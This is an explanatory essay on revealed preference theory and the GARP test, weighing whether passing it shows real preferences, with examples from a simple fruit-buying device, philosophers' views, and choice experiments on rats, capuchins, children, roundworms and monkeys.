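The chance calculations so far assume a particular kind of irrational chooser. In *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026) try to avoid this assumption by asking how many purchases an economist needs to detect any chooser who deviates from rationality by more than a given amount. They point out that ten purchases without a contradiction may be too few, just as a student can pass a ten-question multiple-choice exam by guessing.

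They make two main assumptions. The first is that the chooser has a fixed, smooth rule that assigns a bundle to every combination of prices and income. Smooth means that a small change in prices or income changes the purchase by at most a known multiple of that change. The second is that the economist draws the budgets at random. They define a chooser's deviation, ε, as the average distance between what it buys and what the most similar utility maximizer would buy.

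With enough purchases, any smooth rule that fits the data must be close to the chooser's actual rule, even on budgets that the economist hasn't observed. If the actual rule is further than ε from that of every utility maximizer, then with high probability no utility maximizer's rule fits the data, so the data will violate GARP. This is close to what someone with the dispositional reading wants, because a pass on enough randomly drawn budgets supports a claim about choices that nobody has observed.

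Guaranteeing detection can take a very large number of purchases. With four goods, halving the deviation multiplies their general bound, which covers the worst case, by more than 100. In their simulations, also with four goods, they distorted the purchases of choosers who maximize a simple utility function by varying amounts, then found the smallest sample that caught at least 90 percent of these choosers. Halving the distortion increased the required sample by only about 37 percent, though the simulated prices varied more than prices usually do in real data, which made the distortions easier to catch. Tests of stricter theories, such as expected utility, needed far fewer purchases, which fits the grocery result.

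Gauthier and colleagues describe their theorems as mainly existence results, because an economist would need to know how smooth the chooser's rule is and usually doesn't. The smoothness assumption also excludes some interesting choosers, including the coin-tosser, who follows no fixed rule, and the shopper who just wants as many pieces of fruit as possible. The shopper does have preferences, but her purchases jump when the cheaper fruit becomes the more expensive one.

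### Reading a reported pass

When a study reports that a chooser passed, a few questions help to decide how much weight the result can bear:

- How many choices did the chooser make, and how many of the budgets or menus overlap? Twenty choices that can't contradict each other may be worth less than eight that can.
- What fraction of random choosers pass on the same budgets, with the same CCEI cutoff? A power figure for exact GARP doesn't apply to a study that accepts scores of 0.90.
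- Do the budgets cross near the bundles that this chooser picked? If they don't, high power against random choosers is little comfort.
- Would a chooser that is only partly random, or that follows a simple habit, also have passed?
- Does the result concern one chooser or the average of many? A group can have a high pass rate, or a consistent average, when some of its members choose at random.
- Did the researchers settle the goods, the prices and the cutoff before they saw the choices?

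## What passing the test does and does not say about the chooser

If a chooser passes a long test on budgets that cross near its purchases, and the researchers fixed the goods, prices and cutoff in advance, then luck and convenient descriptions of the choices are poor explanations for the result. But a very simple machine could also pass such a test.

### A device that passes every time

A device could buy fruit by reading the prices of apples and oranges and the amount of money available, spending half the money on each fruit, and doing nothing else. With $8, it would buy 4 apples and 2 oranges on Monday, when apples are $1 and oranges are $2, and 2 apples and 4 oranges on Tuesday, when the prices swap, just as the consistent shopper did.

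The device passes GARP on any list of budgets. Say apples cost p, oranges cost q, and it has m dollars. If it can afford x apples and y oranges, then px + qy is at most m. Two amounts with a fixed total have the largest product when they are equal, so px × qy is at most (m/2)². Dividing by pq shows that xy is at most m/(2p) × m/(2q), which is the product for the bundle the device buys. The device therefore always buys the affordable bundle with the highest xy. Because it maximizes the same function every time, its choices can't violate GARP.

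Other simple rules pass too. A device that spends everything on apples maximizes x. Afriat's theorem guarantees a utility function that also increases with oranges, and for any finite list of purchases, x + εy works if ε is smaller than the lowest ratio of the orange price to the apple price. A device that buys one apple for every orange maximizes the smaller of x and y. But a device that spends everything on whichever fruit is more expensive buys 4 oranges on Monday and 4 apples on Tuesday, each of which would have cost $4 on the other day. It fails GARP, with a CCEI of 0.5. The rules that pass are as mechanical as the one that fails.

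A person who likes a balanced bowl of fruit and ranks bundles by xy would buy the same bundle as the halving device at every combination of prices and income, so testing them on more budgets cannot distinguish them. A test with high power doesn't help either, because the device's choices are perfectly consistent.

### Choices as the whole subject

Some economists would see no problem here. In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) argue that economics should study choices, not minds. Dietrich and List attribute three claims to them: only evidence about choices should count in testing an economic theory, a theory's content is only what it implies about choices, and a theory should ideally represent people as maximizing something. If these claims are right, "it halves its money" and "she likes a balanced bowl" are the same economic theory in different words.

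For many purposes this is fine. A greengrocer can predict that either customer will buy half as many apples if he doubles the price. Gul and Pesendorfer are also concerned with what economics needs, so they could agree that the device has no tastes in the everyday sense but reply that economists don't need that sense.

Dietrich and List object that the evidence available to a science changes. For decades physicists had only theoretical reasons to believe in the Higgs boson, and then they built an instrument that could detect it. Economists may likewise come to use what people say or measurements of their brains as evidence, and we could open up the device. Dietrich and List also distinguish the evidence for a theory from its content. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about the people who used them. In the same way, a theory based on purchases can be about what produced them,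 and "it halves its money" and "it compares bundles" are different claims about what happens inside the device.

Some differences between theories that fit the same choices are only differences in notation, as when two economists represent the same ranking with different utility numbers. But if the economists disagree about whether the device compares bundles, one of them is wrong, and opening the device would show which. *How mindless is standard economics really?* goes further than Dietrich and List, arguing that standard economics already uses evidence other than choices, because its theories have content that no general procedure for observing choices could reveal.

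The mindless approach also looks odd when economists use it to judge whether people are better off. According to Dietrich and List, Gul and Pesendorfer consider little more than whether a change would give somebody more of what he chooses without giving anyone else less. By that standard, sending the device an extra crate of oranges would be an improvement, though few people would think so unless somebody was going to eat the oranges.

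Critics have also complained that a pattern of choices can't explain the choices that make it up. If "she prefers apples" only means that she chooses apples, it can't be the reason she chose them. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that these critics assume the wrong view of explanation. On her unificationist view, roughly, we explain things by bringing many of them under a few patterns. The function xy does this well, since it covers every purchase the person will ever make. But it covers the device's purchases equally well, and so does the rule "spends half on each". Unification therefore gives us no reason to say that the device buys balanced bundles because it prefers them.

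### The belief problem

A choice depends on what the chooser believes about the options, as well as on how it ranks them. Guala gives the example of Tony, who prefers Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli but thinks Vesuvio is closed tonight, so he goes to Bella Napoli. Vincent has the opposite preference and thinks both are open, so he also goes to Bella Napoli.

If we knew what each man believed, we could work out what he prefers, and if we knew what he prefers, we could often work out what he believes, but we can't work out either from his choice alone. Guala thinks this defeats the project of defining preferences by behaviour, because the economist has to bring in beliefs, the sort of inner state she wanted to avoid. Defining beliefs by behaviour doesn't help, since that would require knowing the preferences.

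False beliefs can make a person with stable tastes fail GARP. The inconsistent shopper described earlier bought more oranges when oranges were expensive and more apples when apples were expensive. Suppose she likes ripe fruit and takes a high price as a sign of ripeness. She then expects Monday's oranges to be better than Tuesday's, and Tuesday's apples to be better than Monday's. Her taste for ripe fruit never changed, but she fails GARP because the economist assumed that an orange was the same thing to her on both days.

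In a laboratory, the experimenter describes every option and gives subjects what they choose, so we can reasonably assume that they understand the options correctly. This assumption is less safe outside the laboratory, or when the chooser can't tell us what it thinks the options are.

Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, argues that economists can accept this point without giving up much. They need what she calls a limited mentalism, which means using the agent's beliefs to decide which options to model her as choosing between. Tony was choosing from the restaurants he thought were open, and Vesuvio wasn't one of them, so we can't infer from his choice how he ranks the two. Once the options are described correctly, "preference" can still mean a pattern of choices. On Thoma's proposal, a feature of the situation belongs in the description if the agent would choose differently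 if she believed the feature was absent.

One objection is that this brings preferences back under another name. The features that would change Tony's choice are the ones he cares about, so an economist who looks for them is already investigating his motives. Thoma's definition also has to cover choices that nobody has made, because otherwise someone who had never been offered bran flakes and toast together would have no preference between them. But a definition that covers what she would choose attributes a standing tendency to her, which makes it hard to distinguish from the dispositional reading.

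Thoma's proposal implies that the halving device has no revealed preferences about fruit. If we replace the apples with onions and keep the price the same, the device buys just as many. Being an apple doesn't affect its choices, so "apple" doesn't belong in the description of its options. That description includes only the price in each slot and an amount of money. The device may still have revealed preferences about quantities from slot one and slot two.

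### Preferences as mental evaluations

Many philosophers conclude from the belief problem that preferences are mental states that cause choices only in combination with beliefs. Daniel Hausman has the most developed version of this view. *What Preferences Really Are* (Angner, 2018) summarizes his account as saying that preferences are subjective judgments that one thing is better than another, all things considered. Amartya Sen had argued in 1973 that people's choices may not reflect their preferences. For example, two prisoners might each do better by confessing, whatever the other does. If both follow a code against informing, they choose as if they cared about each other's sentences, although each may care only about his own.

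By Hausman's definition the device has no preferences, because it never compares one bundle with another. On Monday it divides the money in two and buys (4, 2) without considering (2, 3) or any other bundle. On the mentalist reading, a GARP pass is therefore much weaker evidence of preferences than an economist might expect. A chooser with a consistent ranking would pass, but so would one that followed any of several rules that involve no ranking.

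But people may not have such complete rankings either. In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Thoma describes someone who drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and staying calm matters more to her. To make her choices consistent, an economist has to rank combinations such as coffee on a calm day and tea before a meeting, and do the same for everything else that could affect her. She has probably never formed a view about most of these combinations. Thoma (2024), in *Reply to Hausman*, adds that the best explanations of people's choices usually cite attitudes to particular aspects of a bundle, not an evaluation of the whole.

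Angner rejects Hausman's definition too, and argues that economics doesn't need an explicit definition of preferences. That may be right for economists, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether the device has preferences.

The person who likes a balanced bowl of fruit differs from the device in having reasons, such as being tired of apples, that would lead her to buy something else if her circumstances changed. If Thoma is right about the coffee drinker, the person need not also have a complete ranking of bundles in her head.

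Dietrich and List take a less demanding view of mental states, called functionalism, which identifies them by the roles they play. A belief is whatever represents the world for the agent, and a preference is whatever motivates its actions. Silicon could fill these roles as well as neurons. Dietrich and List hold a weak version, in which playing the role indicates a mental state but isn't all there is to having one. The halving rule fills part of a preference's role because it produces the device's purchases. But a person's preference also combines with beliefs and produces different actions when those beliefs change, and nothing in the device functions as a belief about fruit. A functionalist therefore has little reason to credit the device with a preference for fruit, though a more elaborate machine might qualify.

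### Preferences as dispositions

Guala thinks that preferences are dispositions rather than behaviour or, in general, mental states. On his account, a system has a disposition if its causal properties make it do a certain thing in certain circumstances. Those properties can be psychological in a person, institutional in an organization and mechanical in a robot.

On this account, the halving device probably has a preference, because its program produces a stable tendency. It also has something like beliefs in Guala's broad sense, because it acts on the prices it receives and would spend according to a wrong price if someone entered one. Guala also says we know mice and hermit crabs have preferences because their behaviour changes systematically when we vary the costs and benefits. The device meets that standard too, since it buys half as many apples when their price doubles.

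The device that buys only apples is a harder case. It buys fewer apples when the price rises, but only because it runs out of money, and no price would make it buy an orange. Guala says that a cocaine habit can't be explained by preferences if it doesn't respond to the cost at all. The apple device is close to that, though some people also dislike oranges so much that they wouldn't buy one at any price.

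Guala gives a human example of the halving rule. Vince prefers the mountains and his wife Margie prefers the sea, so the family splits each holiday equally between the two. Their choices would pass GARP and fit a utility function that requires equal days in each place, but neither Vince nor Margie has the taste that the function describes. Guala says that the preference belongs to the household and that the rule causes it. That seems a reasonable way to speak, as long as nobody infers that someone in the family likes to divide holidays equally.

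Daniel Dennett's view, which he developed in the 1970s and 1980s, also doesn't depend on what the chooser is made of. He held that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by attributing them to it, which he called taking the intentional stance. Taken alone, this would give nearly everything beliefs and desires. We could predict that a lectern will stay where it is by saying that it wants to be there, but Dennett pointed out that we could already predict this without attributing a desire to it. The halving device is similar. "It wants a balanced bowl of fruit" correctly predicts its choices for every budget, but so does "it spends half on each", which takes less work to apply and still predicts correctly when someone swaps the apples for onions. Nobody has a short mechanical rule that predicts a person's choices as well as her preferences do. Dennett treated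 the difference between simple devices and people as one of degree, so on his view the device has a preference only in a very thin sense.

### Evidence that would add to a pass

To get beyond GARP, we need situations in which the device and the person would act differently. It helps to add a third chooser, a scoring program that multiplies the number of apples by the number of oranges in each affordable bundle and buys the bundle with the highest product. All three make the same purchases on every budget.

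| Situation | Halving device | Scoring program | Person who likes balance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New prices and income | Spends half on each fruit | Spends half on each fruit | Spends half on each fruit |
| A direct choice between (4, 2) and (3, 3) | Has no rule for this | Takes (3, 3) | Takes (3, 3) |
| News that the "apples" are really onions | Keeps buying | Keeps buying | Stops buying |
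| An apple bought elsewhere makes her ill | Keeps buying | Keeps buying | Probably buys fewer |
| Process before a purchase | Divides the money in two | Scores the bundles | Weighs up the fruit, or follows a habit |

Predicting new purchases is the natural way to move from the consistency reading to the dispositional one. GARP restricts what the consistent shopper can buy next. Suppose that both fruits cost $1 and she has $6. If she bought more than 4 apples, her bundle would have cost less than $8 on Monday, so Monday's (4, 2) would be strictly revealed preferred to it. But (4, 2) costs exactly $6 now, so the new bundle would also be revealed preferred to (4, 2), and she would fail GARP. Tuesday's purchase rules out fewer than 2 apples in the same way. To pass, she must buy between 2 and 4 apples, which a random chooser would do one time in three. The function xy more precisely predicts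 3 apples and 3 oranges.

The sharper kind of success supports the dispositional reading, but it isn't evidence for or against the mentalist one, because the function predicts the device's purchases as well as it predicts the person's.

Testing a chooser on new budgets still tests only one kind of choice. If a tendency to choose concerns the fruit itself, it should also show up when the experimenter offers two bundles directly, proposes a swap, or makes the chooser work for an orange. A person who ranks bundles by xy will swap an apple for an orange if she has (4, 2), because that raises xy from 8 to 9, but will refuse the same swap if she has (3, 3), because that lowers it from 9 to 8. Consistent choices across these situations support the dispositional reading over a much wider range. They also give some support to the mentalist reading, because a single ranking inside the chooser would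 explain them, although the scoring program would pass these tests too.

People's choices aren't always consistent in this way. Guala discusses Prospect Theory, in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and that losses weigh more than gains. Someone might therefore refuse to sell an orange for a price she would never have paid for it. Guala still counts this as a preference, with a more complicated structure. A mismatch between two kinds of choice is evidence against a preference only if nothing stable predicts the mismatch.

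We can address the belief problem by changing the information an agent has. Tony and Vincent had made identical choices, but if we tell them that Vesuvio is open, Tony will go there and Vincent won't. In another of Guala's examples, neither Tony nor Vince gives to a Christmas fair, Tony because he expects his neighbours to give nothing and Vince because he hates such fairs. Tony might give if he heard that the neighbours had contributed. Responses like these support Guala's version of the dispositional reading, in which the disposition depends on beliefs. They also support the mentalist reading, because we would expect them if separate beliefs and preferences combined to cause the choice. Both machines in the table fail this test for fruit, but a program that read labels and checked them against a list could pass it, so the test is not conclusive.

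Psychologists who study learning use a related test called outcome devaluation. They make a good less valuable to the chooser without changing how the chooser gets it, then see whether the chooser still picks it. The loss of value has to happen separately from the buying, because a mechanism that simply drops unrewarded actions would also eventually stop buying apples if it kept buying them and falling ill. But if the chooser eats a bad apple at a friend's house and buys fewer on its next trip to the shop, it must have connected buying apples with what apples are now worth to it. That result favours the mentalist reading more than any list of purchases could.

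Continuing to buy is harder to interpret. In Guala's example, Tony once fell ill after eating pepperoni pizza and then refused it three times, first from a gut feeling, then because he remembered the illness, and finally from habit. If he had fallen ill for a different reason and kept ordering pepperoni out of habit, we should conclude only that this order no longer depended on his preferences, not that he had none.

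Devaluation can also make the chooser with the better claim to preferences fail GARP. If the inconsistent shopper ate a bad orange on Monday night, she had good reason to buy fewer oranges on Tuesday, but her choices still violate GARP. The halving device passes on the same two budgets because nothing that happens to an orange can affect its choices.

The last kind of evidence comes from inside the chooser. A mechanism that represents value would contain a quantity that is higher for options the chooser ranks higher, is also calculated for options the chooser rejects, and changes the choice when altered. The scoring program has such a quantity, since replacing its multiplication with another formula would change what it buys, but the halving device does not. This evidence bears mainly on the mentalist reading. It adds little to the dispositional reading, which allows the same tendency to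 have many causes, though knowing the cause helps predict when the tendency will break down.

Finding such a quantity may not satisfy everyone. A functionalist could accept the scoring program's products as a primitive sort of preference, while someone who thinks preferring involves caring about the outcome will say that the program only calculates a number. The search also has to be at the right level. Dietrich and List reject the idea that economists should replace mental states with brain processes, because the same mental state could have different physical causes. Failing to find value in one circuit therefore doesn't show that a chooser has no preferences.

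### Whether a failure rules out preferences

On the consistency reading, failing GARP rules out only preferences of the kind being tested, over the goods as the economist described them. A chooser with a CCEI of 0.99 fails, but it makes sense to say that it nearly has such preferences.

On the dispositional reading, failing a test doesn't rule out preferences, because a stable tendency can produce circular choices. In another of Guala's examples, someone chooses between three cars. Car X is the most comfortable, followed by Y and Z. Car Z is the fastest, followed by X and Y. Car Y has the best price, followed by Z and X. To avoid comparing everything at once, he takes the car in each pair that is better on more counts. He picks X over Y for comfort and speed, Y over Z for comfort and price, and Z over X for speed and price. He will make these three choices every time, and anyone who knows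 his method can predict them. Guala calls his preferences intransitive, which would be a contradiction in terms on the consistency reading. Failures with no stable pattern, such as those of a chooser that tosses coins, would count against a disposition.

On the mentalist reading, failing the test is even weaker evidence that the chooser lacks preferences. The chooser may have made a slip, or followed a rule that overrode its wishes, as Sen's prisoners did. Its evaluations may also be incomplete. Somebody who prefers any fruit to no fruit but has never decided between apples and oranges could choose between them haphazardly and contradict herself. She still has preferences, but they don't form a complete ranking.

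## Tests on animals and children

A device that splits its money equally between two goods passes GARP because somebody built it that way. A rat's or a worm's pass might be more interesting because nobody designed the animal to pass. But animals don't use money, and an experimenter can't explain the options to them. The experimenter first has to create a budget by giving the animal something scarce to spend and two goods that use it up at different rates.

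| Chooser | What it spends | What sets the price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rats and pigeons | A limited number of lever presses | The amount of food per press |
| Capuchin monkeys | Tokens | The amount of food per token |
| Roundworms | Swallows during 12 minutes of feeding | The density of bacteria in the liquid |

### Rats with a limited number of presses

John Kagel, Raymond Battalio and their colleagues began running such experiments on rats and pigeons in the 1970s. As Harbaugh and colleagues describe the usual procedure, the animal lives with one budget for about two weeks, until its consumption settles, and then the experimenters change the prices.

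For example, suppose a rat has 100 presses, and each press gets it either a food pellet or a sip of water. It takes 50 of each. The experimenters then require two presses for a pellet and give the rat 150 presses, just enough to get the same bundle again. Economists call this a compensated price rise. If the rat now takes more than 50 pellets, it violates GARP. A bundle of 60 pellets and 30 sips, for instance, takes 150 presses now but would have taken only 90 before, when the rat used 100 presses to get 50 of each.

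Harbaugh and colleagues report that 87 percent of the rats and 81 percent of the pigeons cut their consumption of a good after a compensated price rise. They add that this test is much less rigorous than the ones economists give to people. In the example, a rat that picked a point on its new budget line at random would pass two times out of three. A rat that chose a lever at random for each press would almost always pass, because it would spend about 75 presses on each lever and get 37 or 38 pellets. The exact pass rate for random choice depends on the budgets in the real experiments, but the reported rates are weak evidence that the animals were doing more than pressing levers at random.

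Compensation also gives the animal more choices, since the rat in the example gets 50% more presses. Earlier studies added up everything an animal took from a budget. Van Wingerden, Marx and Kalenscher (2015) point out in *Budget Constraints Affect Male Rats' Choices between Differently Priced Commodities* that this left it unclear whether compensation changed how rats chose or only how many choices they made.

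When animals earn rewards by pressing, it is also easy to mistake a change in the number of presses required for a change in preference. *A Review of Behavioral Economic Manipulations Affecting Drug versus Nondrug Choice* describes rats that could press for either alcohol or time with another rat. When each required one press, the rats chose alcohol about 80 percent of the time. When alcohol required 24 presses, they chose the two equally often, and the experimenters concluded that alcohol had become less attractive. But about 95 percent of the rats' presses were now for alcohol, so someone counting presses would conclude the opposite. Neither count measures a preference in the economist's sense, because the rats could have ranked bundles of alcohol and social time the same way throughout and chosen differently only because alcohol required more presses.

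### Capuchins with tokens

Capuchin monkeys can learn to trade tokens for food, and they respond to how much food a token buys. In *Capuchin monkeys do not show human-like pricing effects*, seven capuchins initially showed no significant preference between two brands. After the experimenters made one brand cheaper, all seven bought it between 70 and 98 percent of the time.

In 2006, Keith Chen, Venkat Lakshminarayanan and Laurie Santos published an experiment in which three capuchins traded tokens for apple slices and either grapes or gelatin cubes. At first all the foods cost the same, and a monkey had enough tokens for 12 pieces. Then apple slices cost half as much as the other food, and a monkey had enough tokens for 18 slices or 9 pieces of the other food (20 or 10 for two of the monkeys). Each monkey chose from each budget several times. *Making sense of monkey business* (Allen, Dziewulski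 and Rehbeck, 2021) reanalysed the data, and the shares below are calculated from the averages it reports.

| Monkey | Choices at equal prices | Share of budget spent on apples | Choices with cheaper apples | Share of budget spent on apples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AG | 12 | 51% | 22 | 50% |
| FL | 11 | 47% | 14 | 69% |
| NN | 6 | 42% | 10 | 64% |

Allen and colleagues point out that most research on animals has tested average choices, while research on people tests individual ones. They applied three tests to the capuchins. The strictest compares every choice from one budget with every choice from the other, and a monkey fails if any pair conflicts. AG and FL failed it, and NN passed. The second applies GARP to each monkey's average bundle on each budget, and all three monkeys passed. They also all passed the third, which allows a monkey's ranking to change from one choice to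 the next, as in the study of patients with brain damage.

AG's results are what random choice would produce, which shows how little the last two passes can mean. A monkey that picked points at random on AG's budget lines would average 6 apple slices and 6 pieces of the other food at equal prices, then 9 and 4.5 when apples were cheaper. AG averaged 6.08 and 5.92, then 9 and 4.5. The random monkey would pass the test on averages more than 99 percent of the time. It would almost certainly fail the strictest test, because AG's 34 choices make 264 pairs across the two budgets, and each pair would have a one in six chance of conflicting. FL and NN give better evidence of preferences, because both spent under half their budget on apples at equal prices and about two thirds when apples were cheaper.

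The strictest test isn't a good substitute, though, because a monkey with a clear ranking could fail it with a single mistake. Allen and colleagues also warn that the experiment may have had little power to detect inconsistency even in average choices. The new budget line pivots around roughly what the monkey was already buying, so an inconsistent average would lie very close to the boundary between passing and failing, where a statistical test can't distinguish one from the other.

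### Children and undergraduates

The chips-and-juice experiment avoids these problems because each person chose once from every budget. The participants were 31 second graders (aged about 7), 42 sixth graders (aged about 11) and 55 undergraduates. They had 30 seconds for each of the eleven pages, then another 15 seconds per page to change their minds. Harbaugh and colleagues counted how many of each person's eleven choices conflicted with at least one other.

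| Group | Average violations | Average CCEI | People with no violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second graders | 4.3 | 0.93 | 26% |
| Sixth graders | 2.1 | 0.96 | 62% |
| Undergraduates | 2.0 | 0.94 | 65% |
| Simulated random choosers | 8.3 | 0.75 | 2% |

The simulated choosers in the table picked each bundle as often as the real participants did, which makes them a stricter comparison than choosers who pick every bundle equally often. Even so, the second graders were far more consistent than the simulated choosers. Consistency improved between ages 7 and 11 and then hardly changed, though Harbaugh and colleagues caution that a more demanding test might show differences among the older groups.

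Adults often fail too. About a third of the undergraduates failed, as did 24 of the 42 students in an experiment by Reinhard Sippel, which used ten budgets and more goods.

Consistent choice may not require much reasoning. Developmental psychologists test transitive reasoning by telling children, for example, that Ted is older than Bill, who is older than Jim, and asking them to compare Ted with Jim. This ability seems to develop between the ages of 7 and 9. Harbaugh and colleagues think a child could do badly on such questions and still avoid intransitive choices. Among the 37 sixth graders whose mathematics scores they had, those with higher scores tended to commit fewer violations, but the relationship was not statistically significant.

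### A worm between two streams of food

The roundworm *C. elegans* eats bacteria by contracting a muscular tube in its throat, and researchers call each contraction a pump. Katzen and colleagues treated pumps as the worm's money. They assumed that every pump takes in the same volume of liquid, so the worm needs half as many pumps per bacterium when the bacteria are twice as dense. The price of a food is therefore 1 divided by its density.

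The experimenters offered worms two foods, *Comamonas* (H, for high quality), on which worms grow quickly, and *Bacillus simplex* (M, for medium quality), on which they grow more slowly. A vacuum clamp held the worm by its middle in a small channel, on the border between a stream of H and a stream of M. Its head could swing between the streams, while electrodes recorded the pumps and a camera recorded which stream the head was in. A worm can only pump in one stream at a time, so every pump in H was one it couldn't make in M, and this constraint took the place of a spending limit.

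Some worms pumped far more than others, so Katzen and colleagues used the fraction of pumps in each food instead of the number. If H has a density of 1 and M a density of 2, the budget line runs from 1 unit of H, for a worm that does all its pumping in H, to 2 units of M. Changing the densities moves the line, and the researchers used seven combinations.

They also varied the worms' experience. Trained worms first spent 18 to 24 hours on a plate with patches of both foods, while untrained worms spent that time with the laboratory's standard bacteria. All the worms then went without food for an hour or two before feeding in the channel for 12 minutes.

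Both groups spent a larger share of their pumps on H as H became denser relative to M. Trained worms favoured H more strongly than untrained ones. When H was dilute enough, even trained worms spent most of their pumps on M, so what they ate depended on both the relative density and the kind of food. Neither group violated GARP.

### Who passed the test

The researchers gave each worm only one combination of densities, to keep it from filling up. Violating GARP takes at least two choices, so they couldn't test individual worms. Instead, they used 203 worms, with between 6 and 28 for each combination and type of training, and ran GARP on the averages. The seven choices that passed for the trained worms therefore came from seven different sets of worms.

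To check whether measurement error could have hidden a violation, Katzen and colleagues simulated 100 million data sets, varying the averages as much as their error bars allowed. None contained a violation. The true averages are therefore very likely consistent, but this does not show whether any individual worm chooses consistently.

The test was also easy to pass. A random chooser would pass on these seven budgets 87 percent of the time, partly because two of the budget lines lie close to one axis. Averages make it even easier, because a large group of random choosers, like Becker's consumers, will usually pass. The real worms weren't simply choosing at random, because their average share of pumps in H rose steeply with its relative density. That response to density is better evidence than passing the test.

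To deal with the low power, Katzen and colleagues turned to the eleven budgets from the chips-and-juice experiment, which random choosers pass only 6 percent of the time. They fitted a curve to the shares from the seven budgets and used it to predict worms' choices on the eleven, without testing any worms on them. The predictions contained no violations. However, the curve rises with the relative density of H, and they prove in the same paper that a chooser whose share rises in this way can't violate GARP. The predictions would have passed on any set of budgets, so the 6 percent figure doesn't make the worms' pass more impressive.

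### Why steering is enough

To see why the worm passes GARP, take two budget lines that cross. Call the one with the higher density of H relative to the other food line B, and the other line A. Because the lines cross, the density of H itself is also higher on B. The worm uses at least as large a share of its pumps on H when facing B. The amount of H it eats is that share times the density of H, so it eats at least as much H on B as on A. To violate GARP, it would have to choose a bundle on A with more H than the point where the lines cross and a bundle on B with less, which would mean eating more H on A. With only two foods, a set of choices satisfies GARP if every pair of them does, so the worm passes.

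The halving device passes for the same reason, since the share it spends on each good never changes. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Someone who buys equal numbers of left and right gloves spends a smaller share on left gloves when they become cheaper, but she still passes. The rats that spent more of their presses on alcohol when its price rose may also have been consistent, but this proof wouldn't show it.

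Katzen and colleagues also found that a utility function economists often use for people fits the worms' averages well. It is called the constant elasticity of substitution function:

U = (β × Hᵖ + (1 − β) × Mᵖ)^(1/ρ), where the exponent p on each food equals ρ.

Here H and M are the amounts eaten, β is the weight on H, and ρ measures how easily one food replaces the other, with 1 meaning that they are perfect substitutes. Training raised both β and ρ. If we work out how a worm with this utility function would divide its pumps, we get

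pumps in H ÷ pumps in M = (β / (1 − β))^(1/(1 − ρ)) × (density of H ÷ density of M)^(ρ/(1 − ρ)).

If β were 0.6 and ρ were 0.5, for example, the ratio of pumps would be 2.25 times the ratio of densities. When ρ is between 0 and 1, maximizing the utility function produces the same family of S-shaped curves that the researchers fitted to the worms' shares of pumps. Saying that the worm maximizes this function is therefore the same claim about its feeding as saying that its share of pumps follows the curve, so the function's good fit adds no evidence that anything in the worm calculates utility.

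The worm seems to divide its feeding by steering. It pumped at nearly the same rate in both foods, so the share of pumps in each depended on how long its head stayed in that stream, which depended on how far its head bent to each side. Worms outside the laboratory also find food this way, bending further towards the side where an attractive smell is getting stronger. Katzen and colleagues propose that some sensory neurons cut a bend short when the food gets worse and others extend it when the food gets better. If their combined effect grows with the relative density of the foods, the share of pumps will too, and the worm will pass GARP.

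The researchers tested only part of this proposal. They recorded from a neuron called AWC, which can cut head bends short. It responded strongly when the food switched from H to M, and more strongly in trained worms. But its activity didn't track utility, the worm's preference for H, or any of the other measures of value they tried. Its activity was highest near the point where the two foods were equally dense.

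eLife published public reviews alongside an earlier draft of *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*. One reviewer thought that simple mechanisms for sensing chemicals could explain the results and wondered whether GARP made the story more complicated than necessary. Another worried that errors in measuring the density of the bacteria, and therefore the prices, could undermine the conclusions. In the final paper, Katzen and colleagues reply to the first reviewer that they use GARP to test for utility maximization, not to model the worm. That is fair, but their proof that a simple steering rule is enough to pass also supports the reviewer.

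A mechanism doesn't by itself rule out preferences, since people's preferences must have some mechanism too. The proposed mechanism compares the food on one side of the worm with the food on the other, moment by moment. The utility function ranks a mixture of 60 percent H against a mixture of 40 percent, but nothing in the proposed mechanism does. On the mentalist reading, that is a reason to doubt that the worm prefers one mixture to another. It might still have something like a preference for H over M.

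Some evidence from outside the GARP test suggests that the worms prefer one food to the other. Learning about the foods on a plate changed the worms' later choices in the channel. In a related experiment on plates, mutants with very little dopamine, a chemical involved in reward in many animals, didn't show the effect of training. Katzen and colleagues also cite work in which worms came to favour the worse food after researchers paired it with cocaine or methamphetamine. Like the person who buys fewer apples after a bad one made her ill, the worms changed their choices because of an experience elsewhere. The researchers can't exclude simpler effects, such as growing more sensitive to one smell, but the halving device doesn't respond to experience.

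### Three kinds of rationality

Katzen and colleagues claim that the worm is technically rational, meaning that its choices are consistent, but not that it is psychologically rational, which is about reasoning. They take both terms from the biologist Alex Kacelnik, who also defines biological rationality. Choices are biologically rational if they promote the chooser's inclusive fitness, roughly the number of copies of its genes that it and its relatives pass on.

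None of the three kinds of rationality requires any of the others. A child who can't work out whether Ted is older than Jim may still choose snacks consistently, which would be technical rationality without much psychological rationality. An animal that always chose the more poisonous of two foods would satisfy GARP, but the poison would soon kill it.

The worms' choices don't look biologically rational in any simple way. Worms grow at a rate of 0.50 per day on H and 0.43 on M, so to grow as fast as possible they should feed almost entirely in the denser stream, but they ate some of both. By the same argument, they weren't maximizing the total amount of food they ate or the amount of H.

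One of the eLife reviewers complained that the researchers never said what the worms were maximizing. Katzen and colleagues agree that testing for GARP doesn't reveal this. They suggest that worms may benefit from a mixed diet, or may keep checking the other stream in case something better turns up. Another possibility is that a worm can't reverse a head bend quickly enough to stay in one stream. In that case, part of the taste for variety in its utility function would result from how its neck moves.

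### Monkeys choosing between juices

Researchers can also study how an animal trades one good for another without using budget lines. In *Monkeys choose as if maximizing utility compatible with basic principles of revealed preference theory*, Pastor-Bernier, Plott and Schultz (2017) repeatedly offered two rhesus monkeys a choice between two bundles of juice on a touch screen. They kept one bundle the same and varied the amount of one juice in the other until the monkey chose each bundle half the time, which they took to mean that it valued them equally. One monkey would give up about 0.2 ml of blackcurrant juice for 0.1 ml of grape juice.

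The researchers found 921 such points and drew indifference curves, which connect bundles of equal value. No two curves for the same pair of juices crossed. The researchers used the curves to predict points they hadn't yet measured, and their predictions were off by 0.02 to 0.04 ml on average. A monkey that ignored the juices and touched a side of the screen at random would not have produced curves, because its choices wouldn't have changed with the amounts.

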